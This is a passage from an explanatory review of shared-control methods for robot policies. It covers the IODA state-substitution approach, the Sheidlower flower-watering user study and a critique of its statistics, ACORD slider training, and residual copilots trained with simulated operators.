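| Metres and degrees | 68.8 | 60.3 | 0.60 m |
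| Each number divided by its typical spread in D | 24.0 | 21.3 | 0.60 m |

Switching from metres to centimetres corrects the choice, but only because it happens to give position more weight. Dividing each quantity by its spread is a standard way to put different quantities on a common scale, but here it makes the problem worse. The owner changed the roll on purpose, but the cup stayed almost level in the watched runs, so roll has a small spread and any difference in it counts heavily.

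It might be better to give little weight to the dimensions the user controls. If a radian of roll counts for only a tenth as much as a metre, the distances become 0.12 and 0.205, and IODA picks the cup at the right position. Ignoring roll would also work here. But in the navigation task, ignoring the user's dimension would leave only y, and every watched state at the right height would tie for nearest, including some on the far side of the workspace.

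### When the search keeps returning the same state

The same numbers lead to a second problem. Suppose that D contains an upright cup at every position along the bed, and that its only tilted state is at 0.60 m with 0.15 radians of roll. With the wrist held at 1.2 radians, the upright state at the cup's position is always 1.20 away from the real state. The tilted state is 1.05 away plus the difference in position, so it is nearer whenever the cup is within 0.15 m of it. From 0.45 m to 0.75 m, the policy therefore receives the same tilted state as input and repeats the same action.

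This does no harm if the action is a steady movement along the bed. But if the arm was briefly lifting the cup at that moment, with an action of (0.6, 0.1, 0), it will keep lifting the cup for the whole 30 cm and end up 5 cm too high. The policy would normally correct this drift because its next input would include the new height, but here its input does not change.

The robot can also come to a stop. A completed run normally ends with the cup at rest at its destination. If the search returns one of these final states, the policy's action is close to zero, the arm stays put, and the next search finds the same state. The robot remains there until the user's command changes the real state enough that another state in D is nearer. If an owner has watched the robot deliver a cup to a spot halfway along the flower bed, D contains such a final state, and IODA could then cause the halt it is meant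 to prevent.

A policy that can travel to different goals must take the goal as part of its input. If the search treats the goal like any other number, it may return a state from a run to another destination. Keeping the current goal and replacing only the rest of the input avoids this, although that combination may not occur anywhere in D.

One way to avoid repetition is to let the imagined state advance by itself. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming the Unseen*, trained a diffusion policy together with a world model, a network that predicts the next observations from recent ones and the planned actions. When something knocks an object out of place, their robot waits for the object to settle and moves its gripper by the same offset. The policy then acts on a predicted observation, the world model predicts the result, and the cycle repeats until that part of the task is complete.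 On a real arm, 83.3% of trials with displaced objects succeeded, compared with 3.3% without the predictions. When the robot relied only on predictions after its first observation, it still succeeded in 76.7% of trials.

A sequence like this could move an imagined upright cup smoothly along the flower bed, but it would also continue if the real arm had caught on a flowerpot. IODA, by contrast, starts each search from the robot's real position. Hu and colleagues also tested displaced objects, but without a person holding one of the robot's axes.

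Searching D also takes time. Deep SVDD is fast because it stores no data and needs only one pass through a network, but step 2 of IODA compares the real state with the states in D. If D held 1,000 runs of 100 states each, a round would need up to 100,000 comparisons. This is manageable when the states are short lists of numbers, but Sheidlower and colleagues warn of delays if the distance is slow to compute.

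*Adapting by Analogy* (Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses this problem for camera images. Its method also replaces an unfamiliar observation with familiar ones. For example, the policy receives images of a pen when the robot has to pick up a pencil. To save time, the method first keeps only one observation from each training run, the one where the arm's posture is closest to its current posture. It then averages the policy's internal features for the best few matches, which makes the motion smoother.

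Gupta and colleagues also tried a version closer to IODA, which picked the training observations with the most similar internal features. With new objects, it swept rubbish to the correct side in only 33% of attempts and never succeeded in dropping an object into a cup. The robot swept crisps and napkins in either direction because the features did not distinguish food waste from recycling. When an expert described what should match what, success with new objects was 76 percentage points higher than with the unaltered policy on both tasks. The system asked for another description whenever the matched observations led to conflicting plans, which happened up to about five times per run on average. Gupta and colleagues note that providing these descriptions could be hard for novice users, and that the approach fails if nothing the robot has learned suits the new situation.

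### What people treat as similar

Even a perfect search would not help if users don't expect the robot to repeat what it did in the nearest state. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) tested how people extrapolate from an agent's behaviour. Its 147 participants saw examples of what an agent did in various states, predicted its actions in nine others, and then described how they had made their predictions.

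In a simulated medical task with disguised names for the disease and drugs, 78% of participants said they looked for similar examples, which fits IODA's assumption. Only one participant reasoned about the agent's goal. In the other task, the agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles, and its movements depended on the colours. For this task, 15% described using similarity and 27% described working out a goal, such as reaching a blue tile. The other answers were too vague to classify. Those who worked out a goal predicted 66% of the actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who used similarity.

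Lage and colleagues suggest that people may rely more on similarity when a task is unfamiliar. If so, IODA's assumption could be weakest for everyday tasks such as carrying a full cup, where most people already know what the robot is supposed to avoid. The participants predicted single actions on a screen, so the result may not apply to a moving robot arm.

People who did use similarity also disagreed about what to compare, so no single d could match them all. The medical task showed each state as a bar chart, and some participants compared the heights of the bars while others compared the overall shape. In the grid task, some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only colour mattered.

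Researchers could try to measure expectations instead of assuming them. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) describes an algorithm that infers from a person's commands how they think the controls work, and a study in which 12 people played a lunar landing game with and without help based on it. This covers only part of W because the algorithm infers what users expect their own commands to do, not what they expect a policy to do. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which participants watch demonstrations of a robot, such as one that tries to avoid crossing mud, and then predict its path in a new environment. If owners made similar predictions for a robot with a tilted cup, researchers could choose the d that best fits their answers.

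Any such measurement would go out of date because, as Sheidlower and colleagues acknowledge, expectations change as people use the robot. If an owner tries to water the flowers without IODA and sees the arm halt when the cup tilts, they will expect it to halt there again. D should include that run if it is to reflect what the owner has seen, but the nearest familiar state to a tilted cup would then be one in which the robot stands still. IODA would make the robot halt, as the owner expects, and the robot would still not water the flowers evenly.

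## Watering flowers with a robot trained to carry cups

In 2024, Sheidlower and colleagues built the flower bed to test whether IODA makes a robot easier for people to predict. They asked 18 people to water it with a cup-carrying arm, and the participants poured much more evenly with IODA than with the unaltered policy. IODA also did slightly better than a robot that stopped whenever the cup was spilling, but many participants worked out how to use that robot within one trial.

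### The pouring task

The arm was a seven-joint Kinova Gen3. The flower bed held five containers, each on its own scale, and small beads replaced the water. During the policy's training, turning the wrist too far or moving too fast had counted as a spill.

Each session took about 30 minutes. Participants began with up to three minutes of practice, moving the arm and turning its wrist while it held an empty cup. The wrist turned at the same speed as in the later trials. Participants then watched the robot carry a cup of beads to three different places without spilling any.

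After that, each participant watered the flowers once in each of three conditions. The robot carried the cup from one end of the bed to the other, and the participant controlled only the roll of the wrist. The instructions were to water the five flowers as evenly as possible and to use as many beads as possible. A trial ended when the robot reached its destination or after 60 seconds, whichever came first.

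All three conditions used the same trained policy. In the first, the policy received the real state, including the tilt, with no other changes. In the second, called STOP, the researchers added a rule that halted the arm's travel while beads were spilling and let it continue afterwards. In the third, IODA replaced unfamiliar states with familiar ones, which was meant to keep the cup travelling along the bed.

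The researchers recorded the runs for IODA and trained its detector before the study, so what counted as a "familiar" state depended on the policy's usual behaviour, not on the three carries each participant had watched. This probably makes little difference for a policy that always carries cups in much the same way.

Sheidlower and colleagues also varied the order of the conditions so that practice would not favour any of them. Three conditions can come in six orders, so an even split would put three people in each order.

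### Pour error

The main measure was pour error, the total shortfall across the five containers. A perfect pour would put 68 g of beads in each. If bᵢ is the weight in container i, then

pour error = Σ max(68 − bᵢ, 0).

If the containers end up with 68, 50, 80, 40 and 60 g, the shortfalls are 0, 18, 0, 28 and 8 g, and the pour error is 54 g. The third container's extra 12 g is not counted directly, because those beads are already missing from other containers.

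If the cup starts with exactly 340 g of beads, pour error also equals the weight of beads wasted. In the example, the containers hold 298 g, so 42 g fell outside them or stayed in the cup. Adding the 12 g of overfill gives 54 g again.

Emptying the whole cup into one container gives an error of 272 g. Never pouring and pouring everything onto the table both give 340 g, so the measure does not distinguish between them.

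### What the robot did and how people rated it

In the running example, the unaltered policy halts when the cup tilts, but the real one did not. When participants turned the wrist, the arm began to move away from them instead of continuing along the bed. Sheidlower and colleagues attribute this to the policy being out of distribution and consider it a large part of why this condition met expectations least. Only the STOP robot reliably halted, because of its added rule.

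After each trial, participants used five-point scales to rate how well the robot's behaviour matched their expectations and how much it surprised them. IODA had the best average on both. The table gives the reported tests for expectations and pour error. In every comparison with a result, the condition named first did better.

| Comparison | Met expectations | Pour error |
|---|---|---|
| IODA and unaltered policy | p ≈ 0.0, Bayes factor above 10,000 | p ≈ 0.0, Bayes factor above 10,000 |
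| IODA and STOP | p ≈ 0.0064, Bayes factor 7.05 | p ≈ 0.020, Bayes factor 2.97 |
| STOP and unaltered policy | p ≈ 0.0099, Bayes factor 5.04 | No test reported |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two conditions had the same effect. A Bayes factor compares how likely the data are under two hypotheses. A value of 2.97 means the data are about three times as likely if the conditions differ as if they are the same. Someone who began with even odds would put the probability of a real difference in pour error between IODA and STOP at about 75%. For the difference in met expectations, the same calculation gives 88%.

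*A Tutorial on Conducting and Interpreting a Bayesian Independent T‐Test* describes the usual convention, in which Bayes factors from 1 to 3 are weak evidence and those from 3 to 10 are moderate. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part II* warns that these labels are approximate and that 2.5 is hardly worse than 3.5. Wherever the boundary is drawn, the study gives overwhelming evidence that IODA beats the unaltered policy on this task and only modest evidence that it pours more evenly than STOP.

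IODA was also significantly faster than STOP. This is expected from the design, because a STOP robot stands still while the beads are falling, and Sheidlower and colleagues note that even an expert would take longer with it. The extra time may also have increased STOP's pour error, since any beads left in the cup after 60 seconds counted as an error. STOP might have done better with a longer limit.

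### Learning the robot's behaviour during a trial

Many participants reported "figuring out" the STOP robot after some trial and error. Once users know the rule, they can tilt the cup to stop the arm over a flower and level it to send the arm on to the next. This could allow a more precise pour than IODA, which keeps the arm moving, so the user has to match the flow of beads to the arm's speed. A single trial was too short to show whether practised users would do better with STOP.

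Five of the 18 people learned to use the unaltered policy as well. They found that they could wait until the cup was almost at the far end of the bed and then turn the wrist, so that the beads poured out as the arm moved back across. Most of the five needed nearly the whole 60 seconds to realise this. Sheidlower and colleagues call the policy's behaviour sporadic, but at least this part was regular enough to exploit.

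These results suggest that a robot can be predictable from the start or become predictable after a little experience. IODA was designed for a person who has seen only successful carries and wants to pour straight away. STOP would surprise that person once or twice, but it follows a simple rule they can learn by watching. The unaltered policy was much harder to learn, and most participants did not find a way to use it in the time they had.

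Which kind of predictability matters more depends on the task. Someone who waters the flowers every week can waste one cup of water learning what the robot does, but someone pouring boiling water for the first time can't risk a mistake. Sheidlower and colleagues argue that getting a task right on the first try is important in many real situations. They also report that most participants in all three conditions wanted to use the robot again, partly because they thought they would do better now that they knew what to expect.

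Other experiments confirm that people adapt quickly. For *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) set up another Kinova arm in a public walkway and had 30 people try to pick up one of two cups. The computer blended their commands with "assistance" that pulled the arm towards arbitrary points away from the cups. Without practice, participants succeeded in 35% of their first four attempts, and everyone succeeded at least once in eight attempts. Some began by moving the joystick to see how the arm responded. Others looked for a place where the arm would hover steadily above a cup before they lowered it.

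Aronson and Short also compared the first two attempts in each block of four with the last two. Over the whole session, participants averaged 0.3 more successes in the later attempts. The gain was small, but about half of the participants had an easier second block, in which they succeeded 95% of the time and so had little room to improve.

Experience with a policy can also change how people help a robot. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), six people new to the system steered a π0.5 policy as it inserted bread into a toaster, after a five-minute introduction. They got about as far through the task as experienced users but had to intervene more often. The experienced users knew the policy well enough to prevent some failures that the newcomers had to recover from.

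The flower study measured a mixture of first impressions and learning. Each person tried each condition once, which Sheidlower and colleagues call a "one-shot" interaction, but by the third trial a participant had already poured twice with robots that behaved differently. Someone who had just used STOP might well expect the next robot to halt too, and be surprised by IODA's steady movement. The researchers acknowledge that the order of the conditions probably influenced the ratings.

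If the researchers divided the orders evenly, six people started with each condition. Comparing only those first trials would be the most direct test of which behaviour people can use the first time they encounter it, but with six people per condition it could detect only large differences.

### Weighing the statistics

Sheidlower and colleagues used independent-samples t-tests, which are designed for comparing separate groups of people, but the same 18 people provided the results for every condition. A paired test would instead check whether the average difference between each person's two results differs significantly from zero.

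The choice of test could have made the evidence look weaker or stronger than it is. For two groups of 18, a two-sided p-value of 0.020 corresponds to a difference of about 2.44 standard errors. If the results have the same spread in both conditions and each person's two results have correlation ρ, a paired test multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ). The table shows how the comparison of pour error between IODA and STOP would change for three possible values of ρ.

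| Correlation between a person's two results | Difference in standard errors | Paired p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.45 | about 0.003 |
| 0 | 2.44 | about 0.03 |
| −0.5 | 1.99 | about 0.06 |

Differences in skill would raise the correlation, because someone with a steady hand should pour well in both conditions. Practice would lower it, because someone who used IODA early and STOP late would do relatively badly with IODA and relatively well with STOP. Skill usually matters more in experiments like this, so a paired test might well have strengthened the result, but checking this would require the individual scores. Aronson and Short, who work in the same laboratory, used paired tests for part of a study in which 24 people played a computer game with three levels of assistance.

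They also corrected for the number of tests, because each added comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. With three pairs of conditions, the p-value for the difference in pour error between IODA and STOP rises from 0.020 to 0.060, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. The two smaller differences in met expectations stay below that limit, at 0.019 and 0.030. IODA's advantage over the unaltered policy is large enough to remain significant under any reasonable correction.

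Another weakness of the ratings is that each came from a single question. In *Four Years in Review*, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) recommend at least four related questions for a complex attitude, since errors in individual answers then tend to average out. They also advise against t-tests on single ratings, because the step from 3 to 4 may not mean the same to a participant as the step from 4 to 5. They reviewed 110 papers with such ratings from four years of a leading conference on human–robot interaction, and found only three that designed and tested their rating scales properly. Pour error doesn't have these problems because it was weighed in grams.

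### Do met expectations lead to better pouring?

Sheidlower and colleagues predicted that people would perform better when the robot behaved as they expected. Participants who reported that the robot matched their expectations, or surprised them less, did tend to have lower pour errors, and the correlations were strong. The researchers conclude that meeting expectations is critical in partitioned control.

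The correlations combine results from all three conditions, and differences between the conditions could produce them even if expectations had no effect on performance. With the unaltered policy, the cup left its course, which would spoil a pour whatever the user expected and would also surprise most people. Suppose four people try all three robots, and their results within each condition include every combination of the ratings and errors in this invented example:

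| Condition | Expectation ratings | Pour errors | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered policy | 1 or 2 | 220 or 260 g | 0 |
| STOP | 3 or 4 | 140 or 180 g | 0 |
| IODA | 4 or 5 | 100 or 140 g | 0 |
| All twelve results together | 1 to 5 | 100 to 260 g | −0.86 |

Within each condition, a person's rating does not help at all to predict their pour error. Across all twelve results, however, the correlation between rating and pour error is −0.86, which most researchers would call very strong.

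Repeated results from the same people are a further problem. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, explain that an ordinary correlation assumes independent observations, and that the pattern across a whole sample can differ from the pattern within each person, or even run in the opposite direction. Their method removes stable differences between people by fitting a line for each person, with the same slope for everyone. It would not solve the main problem here, because each person's three results came from three different conditions. An analysis would also have to remove the average effect of each condition, or look at the 18 participants within one condition at a time.

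It is also hard to separate cause from effect because participants gave their ratings after each trial, when they had already seen how well they had poured. Someone who had just emptied most of the cup over one flower might decide that the robot had not behaved as expected, while someone who had poured well might overlook an odd movement.

It would help to ask participants before each trial to draw the path that the cup would take once they turned the wrist, so that researchers could compare the drawing with the real path. Researchers could also keep the robot's behaviour the same and change only what people expect. For example, they could show half of the STOP users a robot halting during a spill and the other half only successful carries. If the first half then poured better, expectations would be the likely reason, because both halves would have used the same robot. *Teaching Robot Policies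 to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* describes a related comparison, in which some participants practise predicting a robot's behaviour with explanations or erroneous examples and others practise without them.

### One motion and one controlled axis

In the flower-watering task, IODA had to do little more than keep the cup moving along its usual path. A much simpler program that replayed a recorded carry, or always gave the policy a level wrist angle as input, might have produced nearly the same motion. The study did not include such a program, so it shows that people do well when the cup keeps moving steadily, but not that searching for a similar state is the best way to keep it moving.

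The search would matter more if the user could also lift the cup or push it sideways, because the robot would then have to work out where it should be along its usual path. Controlling more axes would also give users more to keep track of. Sheidlower and colleagues chose a single axis partly because their participants were fairly new to teleoperation. Two of them described themselves as robot experts, and the others had at least used something like a robot vacuum cleaner.

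No other group appears to have repeated the experiment, although the researchers have released their code. AABL, the Tufts University laboratory that ran the study, lists no later test of IODA in its *Publications*, but the newest entries date from August 2024 and the laboratory warns that the list may be out of date. Sheidlower completed a doctoral thesis, *Empowering Approaches for Creative, Intentional, and Informed Use of Robots*, in 2025.

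### When the spill is an accident

Every spill in the study was deliberate. In ordinary use, a robot that carries drinks will also spill by accident. Stopping is then usually right because it keeps the liquid in one place, and Sheidlower and colleagues describe it as likely desirable for a policy that carries liquids. IODA would prevent this learned response, because it treats an unfamiliar state the same way whatever caused it. If the user accidentally tilts a cup of hot tea, the policy receives an upright cup as its input, so the arm keeps moving.

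Suppose the arm moves at 5 cm per second, and the owner takes two seconds to notice the slip and level the cup. A robot that halts spills the tea in one place, while a robot using IODA spreads it along 10 cm of the table or someone's lap. The owner may not know that the policy had a protective response that could be lost.

One reply is that the user intends the spill. In the study, IODA operated only while a person was sharing control, and that person could level the cup at any moment. Someone who keeps turning the wrist over a flower bed fairly clearly wants to pour. If the robot kept the cup level anyway, it would stop the user from doing a legitimate job, as an overcautious safety feature can.

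This reply is convincing for the flower bed, but a slip and a deliberate turn can produce the same command at the start of a tilt. IODA can also hide changes that the user did not intend. An owner who tilts the cup on purpose has agreed to a spill, but not to a collision. If the policy's state includes the force on the gripper and the cup catches on a flowerpot, the nearest familiar state will probably contain an ordinary force, so the policy will keep pushing.

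The risk would be greater in a car. Sheidlower and colleagues suggest that similar problems could arise in autonomous driving, for instance when driving onto the pavement would avoid a more serious accident. Suppose a person steered the car onto the pavement while a policy controlled its speed. With IODA, the policy might receive the nearest familiar state, a clear stretch of road, and so might not brake for a pedestrian, even though the driver would want it to.

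A designer could reduce these risks by requiring the user to hold down a "pour" button before IODA replaces anything. If IODA replaced only the tilt in the state, the policy could keep responding to obstacles and unusual forces. Limits on force and speed could also work outside the policy and always use the real state, as the spill rule did in the STOP condition. A light on the arm could show the user when the policy is acting on an imagined state.

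Testing the downside of IODA would require a different task. Researchers could ask people to deliver a full cup, tilt the wrist without warning in some trials, and measure how far the beads spread before the person recovered. STOP would probably do better than IODA on that test. Pour error could not measure this difference, because it counts a bead on the table the same wherever it lands.

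## Training a policy to expect the user's input

IODA changes the input to a trained policy without changing the policy itself. A designer who expects users to interfere can instead prepare the policy for their input during training. Self-Trajectory Augmentation did part of this by having agents practise from unusual postures, but nobody gave those agents commands while they ran. Two newer systems include user input throughout training. ACORD trains a robot with every setting of the sliders that its user will later move. The residual copilot, which corrects a person's commands during delicate assembly work, trains with a simulated operator.

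### Sliders as part of the state

In *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots*, Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that completes a known task by itself while the user changes how it does so. For example, someone might slow down a dishwashing robot when it reaches their favourite mug. The robot must keep making progress without failing, and the user must be able to understand each control and adjust it while the robot works.

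ACORD (Adjustable Control of RL Dynamics) trains a policy to expect the user's input. The designer picks one or more of the numbers in the robot's state, such as its speed, and gives each a control k between 0 and 1. ACORD appends these controls to the state, so when the user moves a slider, the policy receives the new value of k along with its usual sensor readings and computes its whole action from both. In partitioned control, by contrast, the user's command affects the policy's input only through its effect on the robot.

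The designer does not have to decide what speed a setting of 0.7 stands for, because ACORD learns the scale along with the policy. For each control kⱼ, a small network Wⱼ, called a discriminator, looks at the matching state value sᵢ and guesses the slider's setting. Sheidlower and colleagues train it to minimise

MSE(Wⱼ(sᵢ), kⱼ) + 1 / (|max Wⱼ − min Wⱼ| + ε),

where MSE is the mean squared error of the guesses, the maximum and minimum are taken over a batch of stored states, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The second term penalises guesses that bunch together. If they all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, it adds about 5 to the loss, but if they span the range from 0 to 1, it adds only about 1.

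The policy's reward at each step depends on what has just happened:

- If the robot has failed, for instance by falling over, it receives the task's own large penalty.
- If a measure of progress, h(s, a), is zero or negative, it receives a fixed penalty, −c.
- Otherwise, it receives the average of −log|Wᵢ(sᵢ) − kᵢ| over all the controls.

Suppose the speed slider is at 0.7. If the discriminator predicts 0.65 from the robot's walking speed, the error is 0.05 and the reward is about 3.0, using natural logarithms. A prediction of 0.2 gives a reward of only 0.69. The error is never more than 1, so this reward is never negative, and a step that makes progress always gets at least as much reward as one that does not. Standing still counts as no progress, so ACORD penalises halts like the one that would spoil a pour at the flower bed.

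SAC trains the policy while ACORD draws new random slider settings at regular intervals. The policy can't learn to maintain a setting if the settings change too often, or to switch between settings if they change too rarely. Sheidlower and colleagues found that an interval of about half an episode worked well.

Sheidlower and colleagues first tried ACORD on a simulated two-legged walker with one slider for speed and another for body angle. The walker responded predictably to both, and could still vary its speed at different body angles. It avoided crashing about 94% of the time across many settings. The reward discourages failure but cannot rule it out, so they suggest adding other safety methods where failure would be dangerous.

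### Painting a house and a heart

The user study was done with a Kinova Gen3 arm, the same model as in the flower study. The arm traced the outline of a house or a heart with a paintbrush, while the user adjusted the brush's angle and its height, which changed the width of the stroke. Progress was h(s, a) = a · (pᵢ − p_brush), which measured the arm's motion towards the next point on the outline, pᵢ.

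ACORD measured the height and angle at the tip of the brush. This matters because turning a wrist also moves whatever the hand is holding. If the tip is 15 cm below the wrist, tilting the brush by 30 degrees raises the tip by 2 cm and takes it off the paper. In partitioned control, the user would have to notice this and lower the arm. With ACORD, the policy lowers the arm itself to keep the tip at the height still set on the slider.

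Sheidlower and colleagues analysed results from 23 people, after excluding a 24th who had ignored the robot. Everyone painted both shapes in each of three conditions, in varying orders:

- **Fixed styles:** the participant picked one of six styles from example pictures, and the robot painted the shape without further input. This was the plain reinforcement learning condition.
- **Shared autonomy:** the participant controlled the brush's height and angle with a hand controller, while the robot inferred which of the six styles they wanted and helped them towards it.
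- **ACORD:** the participant moved two sliders on a screen.

Afterwards, 82% agreed that they had control over the robot with ACORD, compared with 73% for shared autonomy and 30% for fixed styles. The table gives the Bayes factors for comparisons with fixed styles.

| Compared with fixed styles | ACORD | Shared autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants preferred it | 17.16 | 2.11 |
| More fun | 79.87 | 5.03 |
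| Better for expressing themselves | 18.40 | 13.65 |
| More control | 6,318.61 | 40.31 |

The researchers had predicted that ACORD would give users slightly less sense of control than shared autonomy. The results leaned the other way, but the evidence was weak (a Bayes factor of 2). Participants described ACORD as consistent and easy to use, and shared autonomy as mentally demanding or too sensitive. However, they rated both as much more demanding than watching the robot paint in a fixed style.

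The robot was most consistent when it painted alone, but drag on the bristles shifted its whole painting away from the outline. Participants using ACORD or shared autonomy stayed closer to the line because they could adjust the brush as it moved. Once the researchers corrected for these shifts, ACORD traced the shapes more consistently than shared autonomy overall (Bayes factor 11.67). ACORD did much better on the heart, but shared autonomy did better on the house.

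Some participants using shared autonomy also invented a way to paint a row of polka dots. They raised the brush as high as it would go, then released the joystick and let the robot's assistance lower it again. This went against the instructions to trace the shape, and the designers had not planned for it. It worked because the assistance reliably brought the brush back down, much as some participants in the flower study learned to use the unaltered policy's return swing. With ACORD, people moved both sliders quickly to make distinct brush strokes. Users can therefore use controls in ways the designer never thought of, provided the robot responds consistently.

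### Visible settings make a partner more predictable

In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) used a cooking game to separate the effect of choosing a robot's settings from the effect of seeing them. They trained a computer-controlled chef whose settings encouraged or discouraged particular jobs, such as delivering dishes. Each of the 116 participants played with one partner whose settings they could choose, one whose settings they could only see, and one whose settings were hidden.

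On a 21-step scale, participants rated the partner about 1.8 points more predictable when they could see its settings and 2.1 points when they could also choose them, after adjusting for the game score. In a further analysis, predictability did not differ significantly between visible and adjustable settings. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing the settings, which suggests that even a robot with fixed behaviour would be easier to anticipate if it displayed its settings. When participants could choose the settings, they found the partner more effective and enjoyable, but they were less forgiving when it ignored the settings.

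In three of the game's five kitchens, participants tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as some evidence that people value predictability over performance.

They also tested whether a chef trained with varied settings is a better partner when nobody adjusts the settings. In four of the five kitchens, teams of a person and this chef delivered more dishes than teams of a person and a conventionally trained chef. In the fifth, they did no better, because all the settings concerned jobs that only one of the two chefs could do, so varying them added little variety to the training.

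### A copilot that trains with a simulated operator

ACORD suits a robot that can already do the whole task. In precise assembly, a person may do most of the work and need help only with the last few millimetres. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, built a "residual copilot" for fitting a gear, threading a nut and inserting a peg, with clearances below 1 mm. The person moves a small model of the arm, and the copilot adds a correction:

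a = aʰ ⊕ α aʳ.

Here aʰ is the person's command, which gives a target position, orientation and gripper opening. The copilot's correction is aʳ, and α sets its scale. The symbol ⊕ adds positions and gripper values and combines rotations. If the person aims 4 mm to the left of the gear's shaft and the copilot's correction is 3.5 mm to the right, the arm aims 0.5 mm to the left. Unlike blending, this leaves the person's command unchanged when the correction is zero. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) had used the same idea, mostly in simulation.

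Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than a human operator could provide, so Sha and colleagues built a substitute for the operator as well as for the robot:

1. An operator controls the real arm for less than five minutes. Failed attempts can stay in the data.
2. The researchers adjust friction, the objects' centres of mass and the controller settings in a simulator until its motion matches the recordings. This gives them a "digital twin" of the arm and the task.
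3. A surrogate operator searches the recordings for commands similar to the current one, picks one at random with a preference for closer matches, and replays the 5 to 15 commands that followed. Random disturbances make it less exact.
4. The copilot receives the state of the arm and objects, the surrogate's command and its own previous correction. It chooses a new correction, and the simulated arm carries out the combined command.
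5. PPO updates the copilot to earn more reward, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.

The copilot earns 30 points for success and loses 50 for dropping the object or running out of time. Smaller penalties discourage excessive force, jerky motion, tilting the hand away from upright, and large corrections. The penalty for large corrections encourages the copilot to leave the person's command alone unless changing it helps.

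The surrogate's search is similar to IODA's and also has to combine lengths with angles. Sha and colleagues chose the weights that best predicted the recorded commands.

### Results with people and with other operators

Sixteen male students used a real arm to test the copilot, which received no further training. Twelve novices did the gear or peg task, and four experienced operators threaded nuts. Each participant alternated between working with and without the copilot. The copilot raised success rates on all three tasks, by up to 30% for nut threading. With it, participants also generally finished faster, and reported a lower workload and greater satisfaction.

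The project page for *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* compares individual participants with and without the copilot. One person's average time for the gear task fell from 16.4 to 10.9 seconds with the copilot. In another comparison, the success rate for nut threading rose from 40% to 100%, but each participant made only five attempts per method, so this is a change from two successes to five. It is probably also one of the better cases.

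The instructions told participants to make broad movements, and explained that the copilot would complete an insertion once the part was close enough and would amplify their turns of the nut. Participants also had five minutes to practise with each method. The study therefore shows that people can work well with a copilot once it has been explained to them. Someone without those instructions might be startled when the arm pushed the gear onto its shaft.

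Sha and colleagues also used a range of simulated operators to test how much the choice of surrogate matters. For comparison, they trained a second copilot with a neural network that imitated the same few minutes of recordings. The scores below run from 0 (no meaningful progress) to 1 (task complete).

| Task and simulated operator | No copilot | Copilot trained with replayed commands | Copilot trained with an imitation network |
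|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, near-expert | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Peg, noisy | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Nut, near-expert | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Nut, noisy | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Nut, imitation network | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

A copilot trained with a poor surrogate could make a capable operator perform much worse. Even the better copilot slightly hindered the near-expert operator on the peg task. Its gains with the near-expert and noisy operators may also be overstated, because the researchers built both operators from successful runs of that same copilot.

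A real operator's behaviour may also change after training. The recordings show how people move without help, and Sha and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently with it. Someone who discovers that the copilot completes insertions might aim less carefully than anyone did in the recordings. This could happen quickly, since the people who picked up cups in the public walkway changed their strategies within a few attempts.

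### How closely a surrogate resembles a person

Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, trained simulated partners as surrogates for human users, without recording anyone. In their partitioned-control version of the game Lunar Lander, one player fires the side thrusters and the other fires the main engine, so neither can land alone. The simulated partners had human-like limits, including a reaction delay of roughly 140 to 190 milliseconds and an inability to notice small changes in speed or tilt. The agent controlling the main engine then trained with 45 of these partners.

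Simmons and colleagues compared the surrogates' solo play with that of 20 people on 22 measures. On a combined scale, the surrogates were 4.12 from the people and ordinary agents were 7.41 away, while two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart. The surrogates held the main engine on for 353 milliseconds at a time, compared with 98 for ordinary agents and 562 for people. But they corrected a tilt in 131 milliseconds, while people took 286, and they varied less from one another than people did in how long they held the engine on.

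So far, this realism has brought only a small benefit. With partners none of the agents had trained for, the new agent scored about the same as agents trained by two standard methods, which use varied but less human-like partners. When unseen partners had human-like delays, it did slightly better than one of those methods and could not be distinguished from the other. Every agent did worst with the delayed partners, which suggests that tests with fast, precise partners overstate how well an agent will work with people. Simmons and colleagues plan to test the agents with 100 human players.

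### Tasks that the designer did not foresee

Suppose the designer of the cup-carrying robot had used ACORD and included a slider for tilting the cup. If a spill counted as a failure during training, the policy would have learned to tilt the cup only as far as it could without spilling. The owner could push the slider to its maximum over the flower bed, and no water would come out. To make the slider useful here, the designer would have to anticipate that someone might want to pour, and stop treating spills as failures. ACORD should then work very well, because its reward for progress would keep the cup moving along the bed while it poured.

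Without such a slider, the owner could still turn the wrist by joystick, but the policy would again not have practised moving with the cup tilted. Sheidlower and colleagues acknowledge that ACORD's designers must know which aspects of behaviour people will want to adjust, and suggest working with users to find out. Adding many more sliders could help but would also make the robot harder to use.

The residual copilot would interfere less with an unforeseen task, because the size of its correction is limited. It learned to keep the hand upright, so it might well resist a pour. If it could change the angle by at most 5 degrees, an owner who asked for 60 degrees would get at least 55, and could ask for a little more to compensate. But the owner would also have to move the arm along the bed, which the cup-carrying policy was supposed to do. In a task that needed precision, a wrong correction of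 a few millimetres could cause failure.

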